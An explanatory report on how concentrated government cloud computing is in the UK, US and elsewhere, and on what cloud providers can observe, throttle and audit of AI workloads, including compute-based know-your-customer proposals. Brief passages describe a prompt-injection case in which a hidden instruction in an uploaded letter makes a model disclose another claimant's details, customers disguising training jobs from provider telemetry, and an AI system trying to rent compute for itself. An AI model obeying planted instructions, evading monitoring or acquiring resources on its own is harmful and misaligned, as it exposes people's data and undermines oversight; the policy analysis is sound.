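# Government cloud concentration and the monitoring and control of AI workloads

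## What a cloud provider controls when a government runs AI

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A cloud provider builds data centres and sells storage, processing power and software from them, usually charging customers for what they use. Tax offices, health services and defence ministries keep databases on the computers in these data centres and increasingly run artificial intelligence on them. A few companies, known as hyperscalers, own most of these computers. They are mainly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. "Government cloud" covers all such use by public bodies, whether in a provider's ordinary commercial data centres or in separate ones reserved for official or classified work.

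An agency that runs AI on a provider's cloud shares control of it. The provider owns the machines, and another company may have made the model. A regulator may have authority over both companies, and so may a foreign government if the provider is based in its country. How much each of them can find out about the agency's AI, and whether any of them can stop it, depends on who controls which parts of the system.

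The usual definition of the cloud comes from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under this definition, providers pool their machines among many customers, who generally do not know exactly where their work runs but may be able to choose a country or data centre. Providers also meter use, which lets them monitor, control and report it. Because a provider has to bill its customers, it knows something about every workload (any computing job that a customer runs) before a regulator asks for anything.

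### From the building up

The lowest layer a provider controls is the building, with its power supply and cooling system. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, writes that large AI sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts. Air cooling alone is not enough once a rack of servers uses more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts, which racks of AI chips now commonly do. Software cannot make up for a shortage of power or cooling. This also limits where an agency can move its work. Cruzes rates the training of large models as hard to move, because thousands of chips must stay synchronized, and batch jobs that can wait as easy to move.

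The network comes next. Its cables and switches connect the servers to one another and to the outside world. The servers contain general-purpose processors and, for AI, several accelerators, which are chips that do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel.

A hypervisor is software that divides a physical server among customers by splitting it into several virtual servers, each isolated from the others and running its own operating system. *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (Zuo, Sherman and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker who breaks through this isolation can reach other customers' data. Customers with large AI jobs tend to take whole servers, and some rent them as "bare metal", meaning the customer runs all the software on the machine. Even then, the provider keeps control of its network, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and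 colleagues, 2024), which argues for giving providers a formal part in AI regulation. The provider also runs management software that assigns machines to customers, checks the machines' health and counts the hours for billing.

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company is responsible for securing everything from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the physical premises. The customer is responsible for the guest operating system (the one inside the virtual machine), its security patches, the applications and the firewall settings. Similar guidance from Microsoft notes that an organisation with its own data centre owns the whole stack.

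Statements like these divide up duties but are a poor guide to what a provider can see. A hypervisor runs beneath the customer's operating system and manages its memory, so whoever controls the hypervisor could in principle read that memory. Normally, a contract and the provider's internal checks on its staff prevent this. Heim and colleagues report that providers promise not to look at customer data without permission, except where they must do so to keep the system running properly or where the law compels them.

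Confidential computing replaces part of that promise with hardware. The processor runs the workload in a trusted execution environment, which keeps code and data encrypted or isolated during processing so that the provider cannot read them. Nvidia's H100 accelerators and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have this feature. It might also let a customer prove one fact about a workload to a regulator, such as which dataset went into a model, without revealing anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that nobody had yet fully validated this use in production. Confidential computing does not prevent the provider from switching a workload off.

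### Observing, throttling and auditing

Control over a workload consists of three powers, which different parties can hold separately. Observing a workload means knowing that it exists and what it is. Throttling it means slowing, limiting or stopping it. Auditing it means checking records afterwards to see what somebody did with it. For example, an electricity company can throttle a data centre without observing anything that runs there, and an auditor with good logs may be unable to stop a workload.

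With AI, a good deal turns on whether the workload is training or inference. Training builds a model: the computers work through a large body of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. Inference is running the finished model on new input. Both consume compute, meaning processing power, and the usual unit for the total in a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. A rough estimate needs four numbers:

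total FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × utilisation

Utilisation here is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach.

The provider's billing records show the chips a customer used and for how many hours. The provider can also use telemetry, which consists of routine hardware readings such as power draw, temperature, utilisation and network traffic. These readings do not reveal the data inside a job, but they differ by type of work. Training tends to hold the chips at a steady load. It also needs little external network traffic, since the data is usually stored nearby, while a cluster that serves a model to users needs constant internet traffic (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*). Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that companies often already collect such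 readings to tune their services. Bare-metal customers are harder to monitor because the provider has no software of its own on the server. A customer can also disguise a job, usually by making it run less efficiently. How often a provider would correctly identify the type of work still has to be tested.

### Renting chips or calling a model

An agency can buy AI from a cloud provider in several forms. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), it rents computing power and runs whatever software it likes, including its own model. With a hosted model, such as those offered through Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, the model stays on the provider's servers, and the agency sends it a request, called a prompt, and gets an answer back. Agencies can also buy finished software such as Microsoft Copilot, where Microsoft is responsible for operating the whole application.

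A provider can observe much more when an agency uses a hosted model than when it rents chips. On rented chips, the agency's data sits inside software that the agency controls, whereas a prompt to a hosted model passes through software that the provider controls. Microsoft, for example, builds safety systems into its hosted models to catch harmful inputs and outputs, which requires processing the text. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can learn useful things without reading customer data, but their definition of a compute provider excludes ready-made models, so the conclusion covers rented chips and not prompts sent to hosted models.

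### A benefits agency, twice

A benefits agency might rent 64 H100s for ten days to train its own fraud-detection model on past cases. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the chips reach 34 per cent of their peak, a figure Heim and colleagues use in one of their estimates, the run comes to 64 × 10^15 × 864,000 × 0.34, or about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

The provider knows which agency ordered the hardware, what it ordered, how long it kept it and perhaps how heavily it used the chips. From that, the provider can probably tell that the agency was training a model. It does not know that the model concerns fraud, whose records were used to train it, or whether it treats some groups of claimants unfairly. A rule for the most powerful models would not cover this one either. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its main reporting threshold for training at 10^26 operations, about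 five thousand times more than this model used.

The provider could restrict the agency's computing by closing its account, taking back some of the chips or turning off particular servers. To act against the fraud model specifically, it would need to know which servers run it, which Heim and colleagues considered impossible in 2024 without looking at the customer's code or data. In an audit, the provider's records would establish that a job of a certain size ran on certain dates, but not why the model flagged a particular claimant. Explaining that requires the agency's code, training data and logs, and the provider has no substitute if the agency kept none.

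Suppose the same agency trains nothing and sends its case files to a hosted model on Bedrock. According to the AWS help page *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS runs the model in accounts that the model's developer cannot enter. The page also states that Bedrock does not store what customers send, but AWS does retain data for some models. Under the terms in its *Data retention* as of November 2026, AWS keeps all prompts and answers for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. It does not pass them to Anthropic. If an agency sets its account to retain nothing, its requests to these models fail. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, also on Bedrock, allows zero retention.

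AWS retains the case files because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to the model, even though Anthropic cannot see any of the files itself. AWS's documents are not quite consistent about how much its staff may read. One allows review of any request to these models, while *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that an automated classifier has flagged. Some customers can get an exemption from retention, which lasts until the end of 2026 for those in AWS's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme.

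These terms also change. In June 2026 AWS still listed a setting that let it share customers' data with model developers, and required that setting for certain models. By November it described the setting as a leftover and said it shared no data. An agency that had finished its privacy assessment in June would have relied on an outdated account that overstated who could read its files.

When the provider hosts the model, it can restrict an agency's use much more finely, by refusing one request, withdrawing one model or cutting the agency off from the whole service. AWS reserves the right to suspend customers who break its terms or do not answer its questions about suspected misuse. It sends those questions to the email address on the account, so an agency that does not monitor that address could in theory lose access to its model.

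Thirty days of stored prompts is a weak audit trail for a benefits system, because the provider's copy will be gone if a claimant appeals after three months. With zero retention, the provider never keeps a copy. The agency can keep its own record, since AWS offers logging and monitoring tools for Bedrock, but that record contains the case file and the answer. The developer holds the evidence about how the model was built (its training data, tests and known weaknesses).

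Responsibility is harder to assign when a failure involves several layers. For example, a claimant might hide an instruction in an uploaded letter, and the model might follow it and disclose someone else's details. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry body called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers a similar attack on a chatbot. It makes the model's developer accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack, the cloud provider for containing the damage, the application's maker for checking inputs and limiting access to data, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach. Each party holds a different part of the evidence. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, but its summary matrix marks every layer of rented infrastructure as both customer-owned and provider-managed, so an agency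 would do better to settle the boundary in its contract.

The table lists what each party can do in principle, but actual powers vary with the contract and the law. An agency that rents chips is its own model developer, so the developer's row applies only to hosted models.

| Party | Observe | Throttle | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Its own software and data; on a hosted model, its prompts and the answers | Can stop its own job or stop sending requests | Its own logs, if it kept them |
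| Cloud provider | Rented chips: customer, hardware, hours, telemetry. Hosted model: also prompts, within its terms | Can close an account or withdraw chips; on a hosted model, can block a single request | Billing and telemetry records; stored prompts until it deletes them |
| Model developer | Only what the provider passes on | Can set conditions of access or withdraw the model | Its own training and test records |
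| Regulator | What the law makes the agency or companies report | Can order the agency or provider to act | Records it has legal power to demand |
| Foreign government | What it can make a provider under its jurisdiction disclose | Sanctions, export controls or an order to the provider | The provider's records, by legal compulsion |

Only the agency and its cloud provider have direct access to the machines. Regulators and foreign governments mostly have to work through the provider. Cruzes separates legal sovereignty, which depends on jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. For example, a government may own all of its benefits data and still depend on a company's engineers to keep the system running.

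Zuo and colleagues, writing about hospitals, airlines, banks and other critical services, call the same loss "delegated control and visibility". Customers who move to the cloud hand over control and also lose sight of how the system might fail. They also describe "compounded dependence", the reliance of a great many organisations on the same few shared systems. A government therefore has only a few providers through which to apply a rule to AI workloads, and a single fault or refusal at one of them can stop the government's own work.

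## How few companies host government computing

Several people have tried to measure how much the British state depends on hyperscale cloud providers. The best-known figure is that 95 per cent of public bodies spend money on hyperscale cloud. The Next Web's *Britain’s public sector runs on US cloud* (2026) repeated it in July, but the figure comes from an earlier Computer Weekly article, *This rise of the splinternet*, and describes the financial year 2023/24.

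Computer Weekly found that 95 per cent of more than 1,100 UK ministries, councils, police forces and health organisations had spent money with hyperscalers or companies that resell their services. The share rose to 99 per cent when Computer Weekly also counted suppliers whose software runs on a hyperscaler's cloud. The analysis covered the 150 technology companies that receive the most money from the UK public sector, using an annual list, broken down by department, from Tussell, a firm that tracks public procurement.

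Under this measure, a council that buys a little cloud storage and keeps everything else in its own server room counts the same as a ministry that has closed its data centres, so the measure cannot separate heavy users from light ones. Because it already includes 270 of 271 NHS organisations and 21 of 22 government departments, it will barely rise if dependence grows.

### Following the money in Britain

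Spending should be a better measure of concentration. In the same data, hyperscalers and their resellers received £9.9bn, more than half of the £17.7bn that went to the 150 companies. The Ministry of Defence spent £1.09bn of that, HM Revenue & Customs £1.01bn, the Home Office £775m, the Department for Work and Pensions £622m and NHS England £442m. Thirteen of the 22 departments spent at least half their technology budget on hyperscalers and their resellers.

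These sums are probably far too high as measures of cloud use. AWS is the only hyperscaler Computer Weekly could identify under its own name. Most of the cloud money went through about 30 resellers, such as Softcat, Bytes and Capgemini. Many of them also sell consultancy, and Computer Weekly seems to have counted everything public bodies paid them. It also counted Oracle and IBM as hyperscalers, so the total covers more than the three companies usually meant by the term.

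The government's own figure is much lower. According to Government Digital Service's *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025), the whole public sector spends more than £1bn a year on cloud, roughly what Computer Weekly attributes to the Ministry of Defence alone. Pollard's *Public Sector Cloud Market Analysis 2026* (2026) counts newly awarded contracts, whose value rose from £1.7bn to £2.6bn in four years. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, found that public bodies bought only £363m of hosting in 2022–23 through G-Cloud, their online catalogue for cloud services. The highest of these figures is 27 times the lowest, and averaging them would be meaningless because one covers payments to companies, another new contracts and another a single purchasing route.

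None of them gives each provider's share either. The CMA tried to calculate those shares for its investigation of the cloud market but could not, even with information from the providers. According to the CMA's *Appendix K*, one reason is that providers classify customers differently. One might file an NHS trust under "public sector" and another under "health", and sales teams within one provider may classify the same customer differently. Another reason is that nobody keeps all the figures on government buyers in one place. These problems, the Cabinet Office said, make it hard to measure the effect of its own policies.

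The CMA's one partial figure comes from G-Cloud, where AWS took 56 per cent of hosting spending and Microsoft, Google and Oracle were not among the top ten hosting suppliers. Microsoft is one of the two largest providers to the British public sector, so its absence probably means that its sales were recorded under resellers' names. The 56 per cent is therefore a reasonable guide to AWS's direct sales through this one catalogue, but it does not indicate Microsoft's share.

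From this and its interviews, the CMA concluded that AWS and Microsoft appear to be the largest providers to the public sector, with a joint share at least as high as in the wider market and perhaps higher. In its July 2025 report, the CMA called the wider market "highly concentrated", with the same two companies at the top, according to Computer Weekly's *Breaking the stranglehold*. Worldwide, AWS, Microsoft and Google together held 63 per cent of the market in 2025, up from about 58 per cent in 2020. These figures are from the analysts Synergy Research Group, as cited in *The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026), a student prize essay at Cambridge. The essay also calls the 63 per cent a share of global "capacity", which would be a different measurement.

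Smaller providers blame this concentration on the way government buys cloud services. The UK has negotiated standard terms with six companies (AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise), and the G-Cloud purchasing framework lets departments pick a supplier without a competition. Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition, which campaigns on cloud competition, told Computer Weekly that some of these awards were worth hundreds of millions of pounds. A newer framework requires competitive bids, but the Government Digital Service told the CMA that departments generally still prefer G-Cloud. Under central policy, departments should use a range of vendors, but the NHS and defence cloud strategies both recommend "hyperscale cloud".

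The CMA thought AWS and Microsoft lead in government for the same reasons they lead elsewhere, chiefly that customers find it hard to switch providers or to use several at once. None of the public-sector customers it spoke to had ever switched. The CMA was not persuaded that buying practices explain the lead, but the two explanations are difficult to separate. The Cabinet Office said that customers already in the cloud might have been less willing to hold a competition because moving would cost them money, and G-Cloud allowed them to skip the competition.

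### Counting network links

Computer Weekly also tried to measure dependence without spending data. Its *Data dive* examined 19 government departments and 10 local councils through the Domain Name System, the public directory that tells computers where to find a website or deliver an email. It traced who owned the servers behind the entries and counted 2,823 connections, including 466 to Microsoft, 264 to Google and 137 to AWS.

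Together, the three companies account for 867 connections, or about 31 per cent. Another 1,894, or 67 per cent, led to internal or local government infrastructure. If the categories do not overlap, only 929 connections leave government, and the three companies account for 93 per cent of those. The Next Web's retelling, in which the three companies control "the vast majority of connections", would be right for that group but is wrong for the sample as a whole.

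The directory mostly shows the public-facing parts of a department's systems: where its email arrives, which outside services may send messages in its name, and which servers handle requests for its websites. An entry that proves to Google that a department owns its domain name can count as a connection. A database holding millions of tax records and the computers that train a model on it may have no public entries.

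The study's "entanglement score" also needs careful interpretation. It divides the number of distinct supplier connections by the total footprint, so using fewer suppliers lowers the score. The Department for Transport is rated one of the least entangled departments, with 79 per cent of its footprint at Google. That may be simpler to manage, but a dispute with Google or a failure at the company could stop most of the department's footprint from working, as Computer Weekly itself points out.

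Although 95 per cent of bodies use a hyperscaler and 31 per cent of the mapped connections lead to the big three, neither figure measures the share of government computing that runs on those three companies. Government Digital Service's *Government’s Cloud First policy is 12* (2025) gives the closest figure, citing an official review's finding that about 60 per cent of public-sector IT systems run on cloud services. That figure covers every cloud provider, and the CMA wrote later the same year that most public-sector workloads had still to move to the cloud. Both statements could be true if the systems not yet in the cloud are the bigger ones, or if the 60 per cent includes a lot of rented software.

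### American contracts

Most of the evidence for the United States comes from contracts. The CIA signed with AWS alone in 2013, then chose five companies for the successor contract in 2020: AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. The Pentagon also started with one company, awarding Microsoft the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, valued at $10bn, in 2019. It cancelled the contract in 2021 after litigation and allegations of political interference. Defense News' *Orders flooding in on Pentagon’s $9 billion cloud contract* (2023) summarises JEDI's history.

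Its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), went to AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle in December 2022. It allows up to $9bn of spending over five and a half years at all classification levels, according to GovCon Wire's *AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle Awarded $9B DOD JWCC Cloud Contract* (2022). Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract* notes that the Pentagon at first thought only AWS and Microsoft could meet its requirements. The contract guaranteed each company only $100,000, and any spending above that depends on individual orders.

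Orders under the JWCC cloud contract, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs, grew from over $200m in August 2023 to $2.7bn in 2025 and then to more than $3.9bn. Perez's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* attributes the last figure to DISA officials. None of these totals is broken down by provider, but one official told MeriTalk (2025) that about 50 per cent of the $2.7bn was for unclassified work, 30 per cent for classified and 10 per cent for top secret, which leaves about a tenth unexplained. The *U.S. Federal Cloud Ecosystem Report*, from the market research firm TBR, says Oracle had won the largest single order by early 2025, when the Army moved its PeopleSoft business software to Oracle's cloud.

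The four companies on the JWCC contract do not always compete for each order. AWS was the only bidder for a $398m order from the Missile Defense Agency, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts, let DISA go ahead with orders for a Navy command that it had given to AWS ($76m) and Microsoft ($65m) without competition. A company called G2 Ops had protested the orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2’s Protests* (2026).

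In August 2026 the Pentagon's DISA was aiming to widen the programme beyond the existing four providers (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*). The following month it invited offers for a ten-year successor worth up to $21.6bn. Few companies are eligible, because only US-based hyperscale commercial providers may bid (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*).

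The Department of Homeland Security agreed a contract ceiling of $2.56bn with AWS in June 2026 and one of $567.9m with Oracle in August, according to *Oracle Books Potential $568M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract* (Edwards, 2026). AWS's ceiling is more than four times Oracle's, but these are upper limits on spending, and the department may never reach either.

Actual federal spending by provider is harder to find. Washington Technology's *2026 Top 100* (2026), an annual ranking of federal contractors, has the most precise public number: AWS received $333.3m in the year to September 2025, including $277.5m for defence. TBR estimated that the whole federal cloud market would reach $20–21bn that year, so AWS would have less than 2 per cent of it.

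Washington Technology's Top 100 ranking must understate the government business of AWS, the largest cloud provider in the world. *How we got our Top 100 numbers* (2026) explains that the ranking counts only prime contracts, which the government signs directly with a company, and leaves out subcontracts and nearly all intelligence spending, which is classified. Agencies have usually bought AWS services through other companies. AWS first entered the ranking in 2026, at number 82, which Washington Technology attributes to more customers buying from it directly. If more agencies switched to buying directly, its figure could therefore rise sharply even if the government used AWS no more than before.

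Prime contracts overstate the government cloud business of Microsoft and Oracle. TBR finds that the two companies win most of the prime awards among the big cloud companies, but overwhelmingly for traditional software licences and support. Oracle's jump in 2024 came almost entirely from services for the Department of Veterans Affairs related to Cerner, Oracle's health-records business. A ranking of companies by federal cloud spending, if based on these awards, would partly reflect how much traditional software agencies still use.

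Total federal spending on cloud computing is uncertain. Data Center Dynamics' *Federal IT budget for cloud computing hits $8.3bn in FY 2025* gives a figure less than half of TBR's estimate for the same year. Civilian agencies stopped reporting their cloud spending several years ago, so analysts at Deltek's GovWin IQ produced the $8.3bn estimate by searching descriptions of IT programmes for words associated with the cloud. They had found the agencies' earlier reports "wildly inconsistent" with contract data. Much of the money goes to software subscriptions rather than computing power. Such subscriptions are by far the leading type of cloud service that federal customers use, according to Deltek's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* (2026), and the company that sells the software may itself rent servers from a hyperscaler.

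### Europe, China and the map of AI chips

The evidence for other European governments is weaker still. Commuri puts the largest provider's share of government cloud at 40 per cent in France, 55 per cent in the UK and 60 per cent in Denmark, calling these "indicative estimates" drawn from procurement data, surveys and published strategies. The CMA could not calculate the UK figure, so all three are best read as informed guesses. A lower figure for France is plausible because it has a sizeable domestic provider, OVHcloud, and a policy of favouring trusted services. Computer Weekly also describes Europe as a little less dependent on US hyperscalers than Britain, but gives no figure.

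China, by contrast, has large cloud providers of its own in Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The usable data on China describe data centres but do not identify government customers. They come from a worldwide census by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins. *Compute North vs. Compute South* lists every public cloud region (a cluster of connected data centres in one area) offered in October 2023 by these three companies and by AWS, Microsoft and Google. For each region, it records whether customers could rent Nvidia's main AI chips: the V100 (launched in 2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2023).

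The researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had a region with AI chips, and China and the United States together had almost half of all such regions. The researchers call countries whose chips suit training the "Compute North", and those whose chips are more useful for inference the "Compute South". The great majority of countries have no public cloud AI chips and are called "Compute Deserts".

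| Location | Cloud regions | With any of the chips | With H100s | With A100s | With V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| EU member states | 29 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 9 | 48 | 81 |

The EU row adds up the paper's entries for individual member countries. The paper's EU total is higher, at 34 regions, 11 of them with chips. The difference matches the combined entries for Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, which are not EU members.

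China had more regions with AI chips than the United States but no H100s, because US export controls kept them out. Outside the United States, only the Netherlands had a region with H100s. A British department that had to keep its data in the country could not have rented H100s from any of these six companies' public regions at the time.

The census is relevant to control because a state can most easily enforce rules on machines inside its borders. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that countries hosting the chips are better placed to use them to regulate AI. Location only partly determines who controls a government's own workloads, since the cloud provider's home government may also have authority over the provider.

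The counts are also crude, because a region with a handful of H100s scores the same as one with thousands, and the census leaves out Google's own AI chips and companies' private clusters. The researchers asked ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers, how many chips each region held. None could or would say, because the providers treat the numbers as highly confidential. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip, so the real gap was probably wider than the table shows. Three years on, the H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip, so the table is better evidence of how unevenly new chips spread than of where the newest chips are now.

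### Government AI is mostly uncounted

None of this shows how much of a government's AI runs on each provider, and almost no government publishes that. The available counts of government AI are again counts of contracts. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found 1,743 federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend* (Horton, 2025) reports that Tussell counted 1,309 British public-sector AI contracts worth £3.45bn between January 2018 and July 2025.

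Contracts like these usually name the supplier, which may not own the computers. One of Tussell's examples is a £35m agreement between National Highways and the consultancy Deloitte for the agency's "Chief Data Office". The searches also miss AI that needs no new contract. If the benefits agency described earlier already has an AWS account and starts sending case files to a hosted model, the cost may appear on its next cloud bill.

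Those bills are probably the best place to look, because the provider's records show which agencies use its AI services even where a reseller sends the invoice. The British government has started to collect some of this billing data. The Government Digital Service is building a system for cloud costs and wants it to produce "a central picture of the total usage", as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. The agency published its first results in June 2025, twelve years after the government began telling departments to choose the cloud first.

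## The theoretical case for making cloud providers enforce AI rules

Cloud providers have billing records for every large customer, and since 2023 several researchers have argued that governments should use these records to regulate AI. A provider would check who is renting very large numbers of AI chips, report suspicious customers to the government and cut off those that break the rules. The proposals are aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which take the most computing power to train.

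The most detailed proposals have overlapping authors. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a system for checking customers. Egan and Heim also helped write *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes a wider set of duties for providers, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent support for making providers enforce AI rules. Neither paper describes a scheme in operation. Heim and colleagues call the 2024 scheme a conceptual model and say that parts of it need more evaluation.

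### Why regulate through the computers

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute, and Heim and colleagues think compute is the easiest of the three to govern. It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place. It is excludable, because whoever runs the chips can deny a customer access, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset can use it. It is quantifiable, because a provider can count chips and hours. Only a few companies supply compute on the necessary scale.

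The largest training runs need so many chips that a cloud provider would notice them. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) calculated that a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 48,000 H100 chips for 60 days. At $5 per chip-hour, that would cost about $350m, compared with about $77,000 for the benefits agency's fraud model. In 2023 a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, so nobody could have placed a $350m order unnoticed.

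Each cloud provider serves several AI developers, so one rule for providers reaches many developers at once. The technology blog Interconnected wrote in 2023 that the United States has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of clouds that matter for AI. Many of these clouds already have banks as customers and know how to satisfy financial regulators. Governments also make other private companies enforce rules. Airlines, for example, have to verify passengers' identities and, in some cases, refuse boarding.

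Renting also gives a government more control than selling chips does. Once a chip has gone abroad, the exporting country can hardly take it back or find out how it is being used, while a provider can end a customer's access at any time. Heim and Egan therefore opposed a blanket ban on renting AI chips to Chinese customers. They thought a ban would cost American providers business and encourage China to build its own capacity, and that the United States would do better to keep these customers where it could monitor them.

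### Rules borrowed from banks

Banks follow "know your customer" (KYC) rules, which require them to verify their customers' identities and watch for signs of crime. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) suggested something similar for AI five months before Egan and Heim did. It called the approach KY3C, short for "know your cloud, your customers and your content". Developers of designated powerful models would have to know the cloud their models run on. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with a customer would have to know that customer, and labels would show the public when AI had made a video or recording.

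According to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023), Microsoft also wanted licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train and run them. AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, would run only in licensed data centres, where the operator could intervene by separate means if the software's own safety brake failed.

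Egan and Heim take many of their details from US banking law. American banks must find out who ultimately owns a corporate customer, scrutinize risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury agency. Regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, which is now a crime called structuring, and others hid behind shell companies.

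The rules are also expensive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7bn fighting financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a cloud scheme to cost far less because few customers would come near the threshold, which is plausible as long as the threshold stays high.

### From the first chip to the cut-off

The scheme starts with a threshold for the total number of operations a customer uses. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. In a later comment, they supported the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. A provider can work out a customer's total from the chip-hours it bills. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry.

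Suppose a start-up rents more chips each month. The provider gets a warning when the start-up reaches 50 per cent of the threshold and another at 80 per cent. The start-up then has to supply proof of incorporation, a tax number and a list of its directors. For key staff and beneficial owners (people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it), it also gives birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. It describes in general terms what the computing is for and names anyone subletting the chips from it.

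The provider checks these details against government registers. If the start-up reaches the threshold before passing these checks, the provider ends its access. Egan and Heim add that identity checks could also stop an AI system that tries to rent computers for itself, because it is not a legal entity.

The provider also looks for warning signs. Some come from the customer's paperwork, such as unexplained funding, a name on the Entity List (the US register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions), or directors with ties to a country of concern. Others come from the provider's own measurements, such as heavy data traffic with a country of concern, a request for far more compute than today's leading models need, or signs that a customer is training a model after saying it would only run one.

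If the customer fits a profile the government has defined as high-risk, the provider would report it to a new unit in the Commerce Department. The provider would also keep a record of each large customer it accepts or refuses. A report would not automatically end the service, but the unit could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that had violated the scheme. The unit could also fine providers that deliberately ignored their duties, and the government might pay whistleblowers. A separate change to export rules would stop providers from selling compute above the threshold to companies on the Entity List without a licence.

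The threshold is a crude measure because a customer's bill covers experiments and abandoned attempts as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim note that the total may be two to four times what the final run used. A customer billed for 10^26 operations may therefore have used only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 of them in the final run.

### Four roles and how feasible they are

Heim and colleagues include this scheme in a larger one that gives the provider four roles. The table shows what they considered technically possible in 2024.

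| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the buildings, hardware and networks that hold models and data | Feasible against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-resourced experts such as state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and the compute they use | Highly feasible; providers already do much of this |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities, the type of workload and the compute used | Likely feasible for identity and for recognising very large jobs; feasible for amounts of compute; impossible for details such as training data without seeing code or data |
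| Enforcer | Slow, limit or end access | Highly feasible for a whole account; impossible for a particular model without seeing code or data |

As securers, providers would mainly help prevent model theft. Heim and colleagues want stricter security standards for providers that can host frontier training.

In many cases, the provider would keep its records and hand them over only when a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them, for example to trace who had trained a model that later caused harm. Verification takes more active work. If a developer said it had used its chips to train several small models instead of one large one, the provider would check whether the pattern of use fitted that account. The favourable rating for recognising large jobs relies partly on laboratory tests. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, found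 that nobody had systematically tested such methods on customers who disguise their work.

The most serious limitation is in enforcement. If a regulator banned one model, a provider that rents out chips could close the developer's account, but it could not recognise a copy of the model in another customer's account. Closing the account would also stop everything else the developer ran there. Enforcement is therefore much cruder than with a hosted model, which the provider can withdraw.

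### Privacy and trade secrets

Critics object that providers would have to intrude on their customers' privacy. Heim and Egan reply that providers already have the billing data they need, so controls at this level would not sacrifice privacy. Heim and colleagues are more cautious about privacy, but note that the customers affected are a few large companies, and that the EU's data protection law is much stricter about data on people than data on companies.

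This works for counting chip-hours but is less convincing for the rest of the scheme, which collects the home addresses of senior staff and looks at where users connect from. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a think tank's view that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with other rules, including privacy rules. It also says providers probably could not monitor what customers do on the necessary scale, legally or commercially, even with privacy-preserving techniques.

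Trade secrets become harder to protect as regulators ask for more information. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) examines a draft US rule that would have made providers report the planned dates of a foreign customer's training run, its expected size and the customer's history of security breaches. A provider can see the size of a run but would probably have to rely on the customer's own account for much of the other information. Confidential computing might eventually help by letting customers prove some facts about a training run without revealing others.

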